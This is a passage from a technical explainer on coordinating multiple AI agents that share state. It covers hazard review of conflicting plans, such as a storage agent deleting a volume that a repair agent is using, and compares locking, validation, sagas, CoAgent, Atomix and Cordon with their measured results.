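Two agents with five steps each have 25 cross-agent pairs of steps and 252 possible orderings, while four such agents have 150 pairs and about 11.7 billion orderings. Since the test only compares lists, software can run it once someone has written the declarations.

### Screening the storage plan

The repair agent also needs a written plan before the review can begin. Suppose the failed service kept its data on volume A, which became unattached when the server crashed and therefore looks unused. The repair agent proposes to:

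1. read the service's settings;
2. confirm that volume A exists and is unattached;
3. attach volume A to a new server;
4. start the service, which then writes to the volume;
5. report.

Applying Bernstein's conditions to the 25 pairs gives this result:

| | Repair 1: read settings | Repair 2: check volume A | Repair 3: attach it | Repair 4: start service | Repair 5: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
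| **Storage 1: list unused volumes** | – | – | Conflict | – | – |
| **Storage 2: start backups** | – | – | – | Conflict | – |
| **Storage 3: wait for approval** | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Storage 4: delete volumes** | – | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | – |
| **Storage 5: report** | – | – | – | – | – |

Only five pairs need a closer look, and three of them involve the deletion. Storage 2 and repair 3 don't conflict because a backup reads a volume's data, while attaching the volume changes only which server uses it. The two reports don't conflict as long as the agents send them separately.

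The grid leaves out two kinds of hazard. One is a conflict between steps of the same plan, which the grid misses because it only compares steps across the two plans. Each plan has ten internal pairs of steps, and these normally stay in order because the agent takes one step after another. The exception is a step whose work continues after the agent moves on, such as the backup in storage 2. The reviewer therefore has to compare storage 2 with every later storage step. It conflicts with the deletion, which destroys data the backup is still reading.

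The grid also doesn't show how long each step takes. The wait for approval can last for days and falls between the listing and the deletion, so it gives the repair agent most of its opportunity to interfere. Yet it looks like the safest step in the plan because waiting conflicts with nothing.

### The review

The next table applies the prompts to the conflicting pairs, the backup and the wait for approval.

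| Steps | Guide word and reference event | What happens | Consequence | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage 2 and 4 | Deletion is early for the completion of the backup | The agent has a job number, but the copying is still going on | Nobody has a full copy of the data | Require the job status "completed" |
| Storage 1 and 4, repair 3 | Attachment comes between the listing and the deletion | The repair agent attaches volume A, which the old list still shows as unused | The storage agent deletes a disk in use | Make the storage service refuse to delete attached volumes |
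| Repair 2 and 3, storage 4 | Deletion comes between the check and the attachment | The repair agent confirms that volume A exists, and then it disappears | The repair fails and the service stays down | Let the repair agent reserve the volume for a limited time |
| Storage 2, repair 4 | The service writes during the backup | Some of the copied data is from before the write and some from after | The backup may be unusable | Copy the volume as it was at a single instant |
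| Storage 4, repair 3 and 4 | The service starts during the deletions | The storage agent checks all 40 volumes at once, and the service starts on volume A before its turn comes | The check is out of date for that volume | Check each volume as part of its own deletion |
| Storage 1, 3 and 4 | Approval is late for the listing | The owner approves a list that is several hours old | The approval covers volumes that have come back into use | Make the approval lapse for any volume that has changed |

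Neither agent makes a mistake within its own plan in three of these six rows: the attachment after the listing, the deletion after the repair agent's check, and the write during the backup.

The hazards can also combine. Suppose the company has adopted the first safeguard, so the deletion tool requires a completed backup.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The storage agent lists volume A as unused |
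| 10:01 | It starts the backup and asks for approval |
| 10:25 | The backup finishes |
| 11:30 | The repair agent attaches volume A |
| 11:35 | The service starts and begins saving new customer orders there |
| 14:00 | The owner approves the deletion |
| 14:01 | The deletion tool finds the completed backup and removes volume A |

The safeguard worked, but the company still lost almost two and a half hours of orders. A backup can go out of date just as a check can. The declared undo method, "restore the backup", was accurate at 10:25, but from 11:35 onwards it was only a partial undo. Reviewers should therefore ask how long a step's undo method remains adequate.

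### A revised plan

The review suggests moving the backups to the other side of the approval:

1. list the unused volumes;
2. ask the owner to approve the deletion of each named volume;
3. check each approved volume again, back it up if it is still unused, and wait for the backup to finish;
4. delete the volume only if nobody has attached it since its backup started;
5. report what happened to each volume.

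The long wait for the owner now comes before the final check and the backup, so it can no longer make either stale. In the earlier example with 40 volumes, there was a 93% chance that at least one came back into use during a two-day wait. At the same rate of change, if each backup takes 25 minutes, the chance that someone attaches any of the 40 volumes between its backup and its deletion is about 2.3%. If that happens, step 4 should leave the volume alone.

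Wording step 4 as "Delete the volume if it is unattached" would not protect a volume that someone attached, wrote to and detached again while the backup was running. The volume would be unattached, as before, but the backup might lack the new data. The storage service would also have to perform the test and the deletion as one operation, because the volume could change between a separate test and the deletion.

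With the new order, the company pays for every volume until the owner replies, and then a little longer while the backups run, but it avoids paying to back up volumes the owner decides to keep. The revised plan also doesn't specify which agent should get volume A if both want it. If the repair should always come first, the owner has to write that down as a rule.

### What pairs still miss

Pairwise review works well when two agents are enough to cause the fault. Suppose the company with copies of its customer records in the east and west adds a third copy in the north. Each data centre has an agent told to save space, and at least one copy must survive.

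| Agent | First confirms that this copy exists | Then deletes this copy |
|---|---|---|
| East | Western | Eastern |
| West | Northern | Western |
| North | Eastern | Northern |

If any two of these agents run together, they can delete at most two copies, so one remains. All three are also safe if they take turns. For example, if East goes first and West second, North finds the eastern copy missing and stops. But if all three agents check before any of them deletes, every check succeeds and the company loses all its records. The six steps can occur in 90 orders, and 48 of those destroy every copy.

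Bernstein's conditions flag the relevant steps. East's check conflicts with West's deletion, West's check with North's deletion, and North's check with East's deletion. But a reviewer can go wrong by considering each conflict separately. If West deletes its copy after East's check, the eastern and western copies may both disappear, but the northern one is still there, so the reviewer marks the conflict as acceptable. The reviewer then accepts the other two conflicts for the same reason.

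To catch this fault, the reviewer should keep the conflicts that look harmless and draw a line between the agents in each one. Here the lines form a loop from East to West to North and back to East. A loop doesn't prove anything will go wrong, but it shows which agents to review as a group. Two agents can also form a loop if more than one pair of their steps conflicts.

A review of pairs can also miss cases where several agents together exceed a shared limit. If 100 gigabytes of space remain and three agents each need 40, any two will fit but all three will not. The reviewer has to add up the demands of every agent that might run at the same time.

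The whole review applies to one version of each plan. In a SHARD study of a computer-assisted braking system, Pumfrey and another researcher tried to continue their analysis as though their suggested changes were already in the design. The resulting analysis matched no version of the design and contradicted itself in places. The study took about 300 hours to cover 73 deviations, partly because design changes forced them to repeat finished work.

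Agents may change their plans after any result, so repeating a full review each time would be impractical. Screening only the new steps is much easier. If the storage agent adds a sixth step, the number of possible orderings with the repair agent's steps rises from 252 to 462, but the two plans gain only five new pairs of steps. Software could screen those pairs before the new step runs and ask for a person's judgement only when it finds a conflict.

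## What the execution system can enforce, and what it costs

Screening can show that two steps conflict, but the execution system has to stop agents from carrying them out in a harmful order. This system consists of the runtime that sends the agents' calls and the services that receive them. Databases have had methods for this since the 1970s, but an agent's transaction can include minutes of reasoning. Much of each method's overhead comes from waiting for that reasoning or discarding it.

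### Running agents one at a time

If each agent starts only after the previous one has finished, and reads the shared state afresh, their steps cannot interleave, but the work takes longer. Lyu and colleagues ran pairs of agents one after the other and then together. Running them together was about 1.5 times as fast, rather than twice as fast, because a pair finishes only when its slower member does. In these tests, a cleverer safeguard could therefore make two agents at most about 1.5 times as fast as running them in turn.

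A queue needs no extra reasoning and no special tools, so it is a strong choice for a few short tasks that conflict often. But it controls only the agents in the queue, so a colleague or another program can still change a file while an agent is working on it.

### Separate copies, merged later

Programmers often let agents work in parallel by giving each one its own copy of the code. Of the 14 developers in *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 also divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch one another's outputs. A Git worktree provides such a copy in a separate folder, with its own branch and its own index (the list of changes that will go into the next commit). Agents that share a folder also share its index.

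In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, Mikhalev (2026) ran two scripts that each repeatedly added a new file to the index and committed it. When the scripts shared a folder, 19 of 382 commits contained the other script's file. When they also paused for 200 milliseconds between adding and committing, all 333 commits contained the other script's file. In a longer run without the pause, four files out of 2,000 attempts were never committed. Neither fault occurred with separate worktrees. This is one practitioner's measurement, and Mikhalev started the scripts at the same instant to provoke collisions. But an agent that adds a file in one call and commits it in the next may well pause for several seconds between the two.

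A worktree postpones conflicts until the agents merge their work. Geng and Neubig built CAID, the coding system mentioned earlier, to manage merging (*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, 2026). A manager agent works out which parts of the code depend on others, and assigns a part only when everything that part depends on is in the main version. Each "engineer" agent works in its own worktree and tests its changes before submitting them. If a submission conflicts with the main version, its engineer fetches the latest code, resolves the conflict and resubmits.

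The table adds a second benchmark to the scores given earlier, all for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in percent:

| Task | One agent | Team sharing a folder | Team with worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Writing Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

The manager told the agents in the shared folder to keep to separate files, so the last two columns compare an instruction with an enforced boundary. Scores were higher with the enforced boundary, by 7.8 points on one benchmark and 3.0 on the other. Results also depended heavily on which files the manager delegated. Two CAID runs on the same library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, and the manager assigned a file that was critical for passing them only in the better run.

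With worktrees, a team took 15% longer than one agent on the papers and cost about twice as much. On the libraries, it took 2.3 times as long and cost about four times as much. The agents worked in parallel, but their changes still had to be merged and tested in sequence.

Line-based merging also suits code better than prose. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes a wiki that a group of agents maintains at Chroma, a database company. An early version, which used Git to combine the agents' edits, discarded more finished work than anything else the company tried. Agents summarise and reorganise text, so their edits don't stay within a few lines. Some shared state cannot be copied and merged at all. For example, a running cluster is a single live system, as Lyu and colleagues point out.

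### Locks held while an agent reasons

Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and keeps them all until it finishes. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same object, but an exclusive lock blocks all other agents from using it.

This guarantees a serializable run. If a step by agent A conflicts with a later step by agent B, B could take its step only after A released the lock, so A finished before B did. Every arrow in the conflict graph therefore points from an agent that finished earlier to one that finished later, so the arrows cannot form a cycle.

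In the canary case, Lyu and colleagues found that locking gave the right result but saved no time. Both agents began by reading widely, which locked what they read. Agent B then tried to add the canary to the list of deployments, which A had locked, and A tried to change geo, which B had locked. After about 16 seconds each was waiting for the other, so the system released B's locks and restarted it. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

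Taking locks in a fixed order would prevent the deadlock, but agents find what they need by searching, so they don't know in advance which locks to take. Chroma's system lets an older task take a lock from a younger one, which must then restart. A restart would ordinarily undo everything the younger task had done, but Chroma keeps every page the task has already saved, so less reasoning is wasted. This works because a half-updated wiki is still useful, unlike a half-finished bank transfer. Chroma's agents lock only the pages they open, not their search results, so two agents could each find no page on a subject and each write one.

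A count of prevented faults can leave out the work lost in preventing them. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), locking eliminated stale reads in every test with GPT-4o, but the runtime did this by silently dropping any operation that conflicted with another.

### Checking before changes become final

Optimistic validation lets agents work without locks. The system records what each agent reads and keeps its changes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If nothing has, the system applies all the agent's changes together. Otherwise, the system discards them and the agent starts again.

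The earlier formula for a window shows why this suits databases better than agents. If relevant changes arrive at rate *r* and each attempt takes time *w*, an attempt survives with probability exp(−*rw*), so the average number of attempts is

1 ÷ exp(−*rw*) = exp(*rw*).

If a relevant change occurs every ten minutes on average, a ten-millisecond database transaction almost always succeeds on the first attempt. A three-minute task needs an average of 1.35 attempts, a ten-minute task 2.7, and a half-hour task about 20.

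This gets worse when an agent reads widely, because a change to anything it has read counts as relevant. In the canary case, agent B had looked at the whole cluster, so A's repairs invalidated its work. B discarded about 32 seconds of it, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

A narrower check would waste less. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares rules that reject an action when anything has changed, when something the agent read has changed, or only when the condition the action needs no longer holds. The revised storage plan uses the last kind, deleting the volume only if nobody has attached it since its backup started. Someone has to identify that condition in advance, and ordinary code must be able to test it.

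### What S-Bus could and couldn't detect

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) builds validation into a server through which agents read and save shared documents. The server records which version of each document an agent has fetched. If any of those documents has changed by the time the agent saves, the server rejects the save, and the agent has to read again and retry.

In one test, groups of four agents planned data systems for eight industries. Without validation, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of something the agent had read, compared with none of 638 with validation. The rule guarantees this result for reads the server can see. The rate without validation was high because all four agents kept writing to interdependent documents at the same time. Khan did not measure whether the outdated saves led to worse plans.

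The server can validate only the reads it observes. In a test on coding problems, when it kept a record for only a single step, it observed 26.1% of the agents' references to shared documents, because agents also used text already in their context. Keeping the record for a whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using. But agents overstated what they used, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

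When four agents wrote one document together, validation made contradictions more common. A language model judged all 90 documents written with validation to be contradictory, compared with 77 of 90 written without it. Agents whose writes were rejected retried until their text was accepted, so a financial plan might set one target of 65% for shares and another of 60%. Without validation, agents overwrote one another's text, which left fewer statements that could conflict. When each agent had its own document, the model judged every result coherent, with or without validation.

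S-Bus therefore preserved more of the agents' work, but the judge did not rate that work higher in either setting. Khan is the paper's only author, most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, and nobody had compared the judge's coherence verdicts with human ones.

### Compensation

A task may run too long to hold locks throughout, or make changes that cannot wait in a buffer. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for long database transactions. A saga divides a task into steps that take effect immediately, each with a compensation that reverses it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the third, second and first.

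With a saga, no agent has to wait for another, but other agents can see the intermediate states. Suppose the storage agent detaches a volume, a later step fails, and the saga attaches it again. In the meantime, another agent may have read that the volume was free. A saga cleans up after a failed task, but on its own it doesn't prevent harmful interleavings.

Developers also have to prepare each compensation before the action runs. Lyu and colleagues divide every tool that makes changes into three parts, which save what a reversal would need, perform the action, and reverse it. Before the tool deletes a database, for example, the first part copies the database's structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterward.

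### Notifying agents and letting them repair their work

CoAgent, a system built by Lyu and colleagues, combines compensation with the agent's judgment. When something an agent has read changes, CoAgent notifies the agent, which then decides what needs redoing.

Notifications alone could keep two agents updating their values forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, agent 1 must set *x* to half of *y*, and agent 2 must set *y* to half of *x*. Both agents read 8 and write 4. Each then learns that its input has changed and writes 2, then 1, and so on. CoAgent avoids this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notifications only from higher-ranked agents to lower-ranked ones. If agent 1 ranks first, *x* stays at 4. Agent 2 learns of the new value and changes *y* to 2, the same result as if it had run after agent 1.

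The protocol has four rules:

1. An agent sees changes made by agents ranked ahead of it, but not by those ranked behind it. CoAgent can supply an earlier saved value or temporarily undo a later change.
2. Reversible changes take effect immediately. If one alters something that a lower-ranked agent has read, that agent receives a notification before its next action.
3. If changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent uses their compensations to restore the order set by the ranking.
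4. An irreversible action, such as sending an email, waits until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

In the canary case, A ranked ahead of B. A repaired geo's image after 15.7 seconds, and B was notified. B reread the image, saw that the change affected only the canary's image, and corrected it with one call. B finished this correction 6.4 seconds after A's change and kept the rest of its work.

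Lyu and colleagues tested five methods on the ten pairs of colliding tasks mentioned earlier, with ten trials of each. The tasks came from office work and cloud repair, and a run counted as correct if it was serializable. They measured model use by the amount of text billed, relative to running the agents one after another.

| Method | Speed | Model use | Main result over ten workloads | Canary run |
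|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 1 | Reference for correctness | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | 13% of trials correct | 31.8 s, wrong image |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 53.1 s |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | Within 5% of serial correctness | 32.8 s |

CoAgent kept most of the available speed with modest overhead. But each test involved only two agents, working on tasks designed to collide. Such tasks are the worst case for locking and validation, which would lose less time if conflicts were rare.

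In five of the 100 CoAgent trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The formal proof that CoAgent's runs are serializable assumes that agents never make this mistake. At the measured rate, 20 runs would have a 64% chance of including at least one misjudgment. That error rate may be acceptable for writing a draft that somebody will review, but not for deleting customer data. The tests used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and stronger models may do better.

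CoAgent also requires information about what every tool reads and changes, so agents cannot run arbitrary commands. A separate agent builds suitable tools on request. Over 71 cloud-repair tasks, it built 25 tools. The agent using them solved 63 tasks, while an agent with unrestricted commands solved 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute this gain partly to the tools serving as a checklist of possible faults.

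### Holding effects back until they can become final

When no compensation can reverse an action, it is safest to intervene before the action happens. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the system can cancel the hotel, but it can't recall the email.

Atomix assigns each transaction a number and records what it reads and affects. Reservations and other reversible actions happen immediately. The email waits, and the agent receives a reply that it is queued. When the agent has finished, the system "seals" the transaction so that nobody can add to it. Transaction *T*, with number *e*(*T*), can become final only if

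frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*)

for every resource *r* that it read or affects. The frontier is the point up to which all earlier work on that resource has finished. If transactions 7 and 8 concern the same booking, the email from 8 waits until 7 has either become final or failed. If 7 changes something that 8 read, 8 has to start again. Atomix can therefore waste long stretches of reasoning, as ordinary validation does.

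Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which a workflow prepared an email and then had to cancel it because of a failure, an outdated reading or a similar problem.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Sagas | 400 of 500 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool labelled incorrectly | 300 of 500 |

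Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods matched Atomix's result of zero but required more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on a developer's label. In another test, declarations that covered too few resources let through 66 violations in 200 trials.

When four agents made conflicting changes to the same customer order, Atomix prevented every violation. Locking the whole workflow also prevented them all, with an average wait of 112 milliseconds. The planning pauses in these tests were short, so that figure is a poor guide to the wait when locks are held through minutes of reasoning. Atomix is a prototype that runs in a single process, and one stuck agent can delay the release of other agents' work until a timeout.

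*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back local changes as well. Its runtime saves file edits in a temporary copy, which the agent can read, and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. It also tracks how each result led to the next, and checks the whole chain before anything becomes final. For example, an agent might read a log containing a password, summarise it, and post the summary to a team's chat. Each call looks routine, but together they put secret information in a chat where it doesn't belong.

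The researchers built 45 workflows that would break a rule if nothing intervened. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. They also tested each workflow against a stand-in for one existing defence, such as a sandbox or an output filter, and these stand-ins stopped 14. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a reviewer approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

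The 45 workflows test for dangerous chains of actions, but not for conflicts between two agents over shared state. Their approvals also came within seconds, whereas after a two-day wait someone would have to recheck the outbox messages before releasing them.

### Which remedy is enough

Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery agents need. Yang and colleagues set out several opposing views in their position paper and argue against each.

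Yang and colleagues argue against relying on better models to resolve conflicts themselves. They say that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, that negotiating in ordinary language is expensive, and that nobody can audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. The arithmetic supports their first point if agents share enough state. If each pair independently has a 1% chance of conflict, ten agents have a 36% chance of at least one conflict, and 50 agents are almost certain to have one. A good model might still resolve these conflicts. CoAgent's results suggest that even a cheap model usually can, once it is told what has changed. Better models should therefore make repairs more reliable, but the system will still need to detect the changes.

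Khan's experiments offer some support for the view that existing database methods are enough. PostgreSQL and Redis, two widely used databases, prevented outdated saves as reliably as S-Bus did, with no failures in more than 800,000 attempts across the three. Yang and colleagues reply that agents' reasoning uses far more resources than database operations, so waiting and restarting waste much more. Measurements by Lyu and colleagues support this when a transaction includes the reasoning. But an agent can reason first, then ask the database to test one condition and make the change in a single short transaction, as in the revised storage plan. Database methods look sufficient where code can state that condition, and much less so where the agent has to read the new information and think again.

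Supporters of eventual agreement would let agents update separate copies in any order, as long as all the copies end up the same. This works well for some data. For example, if two agents each add a name to the list of protected volumes, the copies can be merged to include both names. Yang and colleagues object that the copies can all match and still break a rule. In the earlier two-data-centre example, every copy of the log could correctly show that both sets of customer records were gone.

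Yang and colleagues also consider the claim that programmers' existing tools, such as branches and automated tests, already solve the problem. They accept these tools as a starting point but argue that agents need clearer rules for isolation, checking and reversal. CAID is consistent with both views. It controls concurrency with Git and tests, and it performed better than both a single agent and agents sharing a folder.

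The evidence for new mechanisms comes mainly from CoAgent, Atomix and similar prototypes, which their own developers tested on conflicts they designed. Much of the underlying technique is old, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge building Atomix from sagas, logs and methods for tracking progress in data streams. CoAgent's newer idea is to have the model judge and repair conflicts, which also introduces the model's errors. This approach seems most useful when repeating the work would take a lot of time or computation, its effects are reversible, and no simple condition captures what the agent relied on.

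### Actions, meanings and outsiders

Delaying an irreversible action, such as sending an email, gives the system more time to find a reason to cancel it, but doesn't help if the reason arrives after the action is taken. The system also can't always ensure that two such actions both succeed or neither does. If a workflow has to send a payment and an email through unrelated services, one may succeed and the other fail. Atomix retries, then reports what was sent and what wasn't. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a runtime cannot do better unless the services offer a way to commit together.

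Changes can conflict in meaning yet pass every version and lock check. Suppose one agent writes a web page promising refunds within 30 days while another writes an email template that says 14. The agents read and change different files, so even a serializable run can leave the contradiction in place. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that research on merging code distinguishes textual, syntactic, build and behavioural conflicts. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to find changes by different agents that merge cleanly but behave wrongly together. Such tests help only where someone has specified the right behaviour, which is rarer for prose and business policies. One option is to ask a model to combine conflicting texts, but when Khan gave GPT-4o-mini the same 45 pairs twice, its two versions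 differed substantially in two-thirds of cases.

Finally, a runtime can control only the calls that pass through it. A colleague may attach a storage volume through a web page, a customer may cancel an order, or a supplier's agent may run on a different system. CoAgent cannot rank these people and programs, and Atomix cannot wait for work it has no record of. Only the service that owns the resource receives everyone's requests. If the storage service refuses to delete attached volumes, that rule also protects them from agents the reviewers don't know about.
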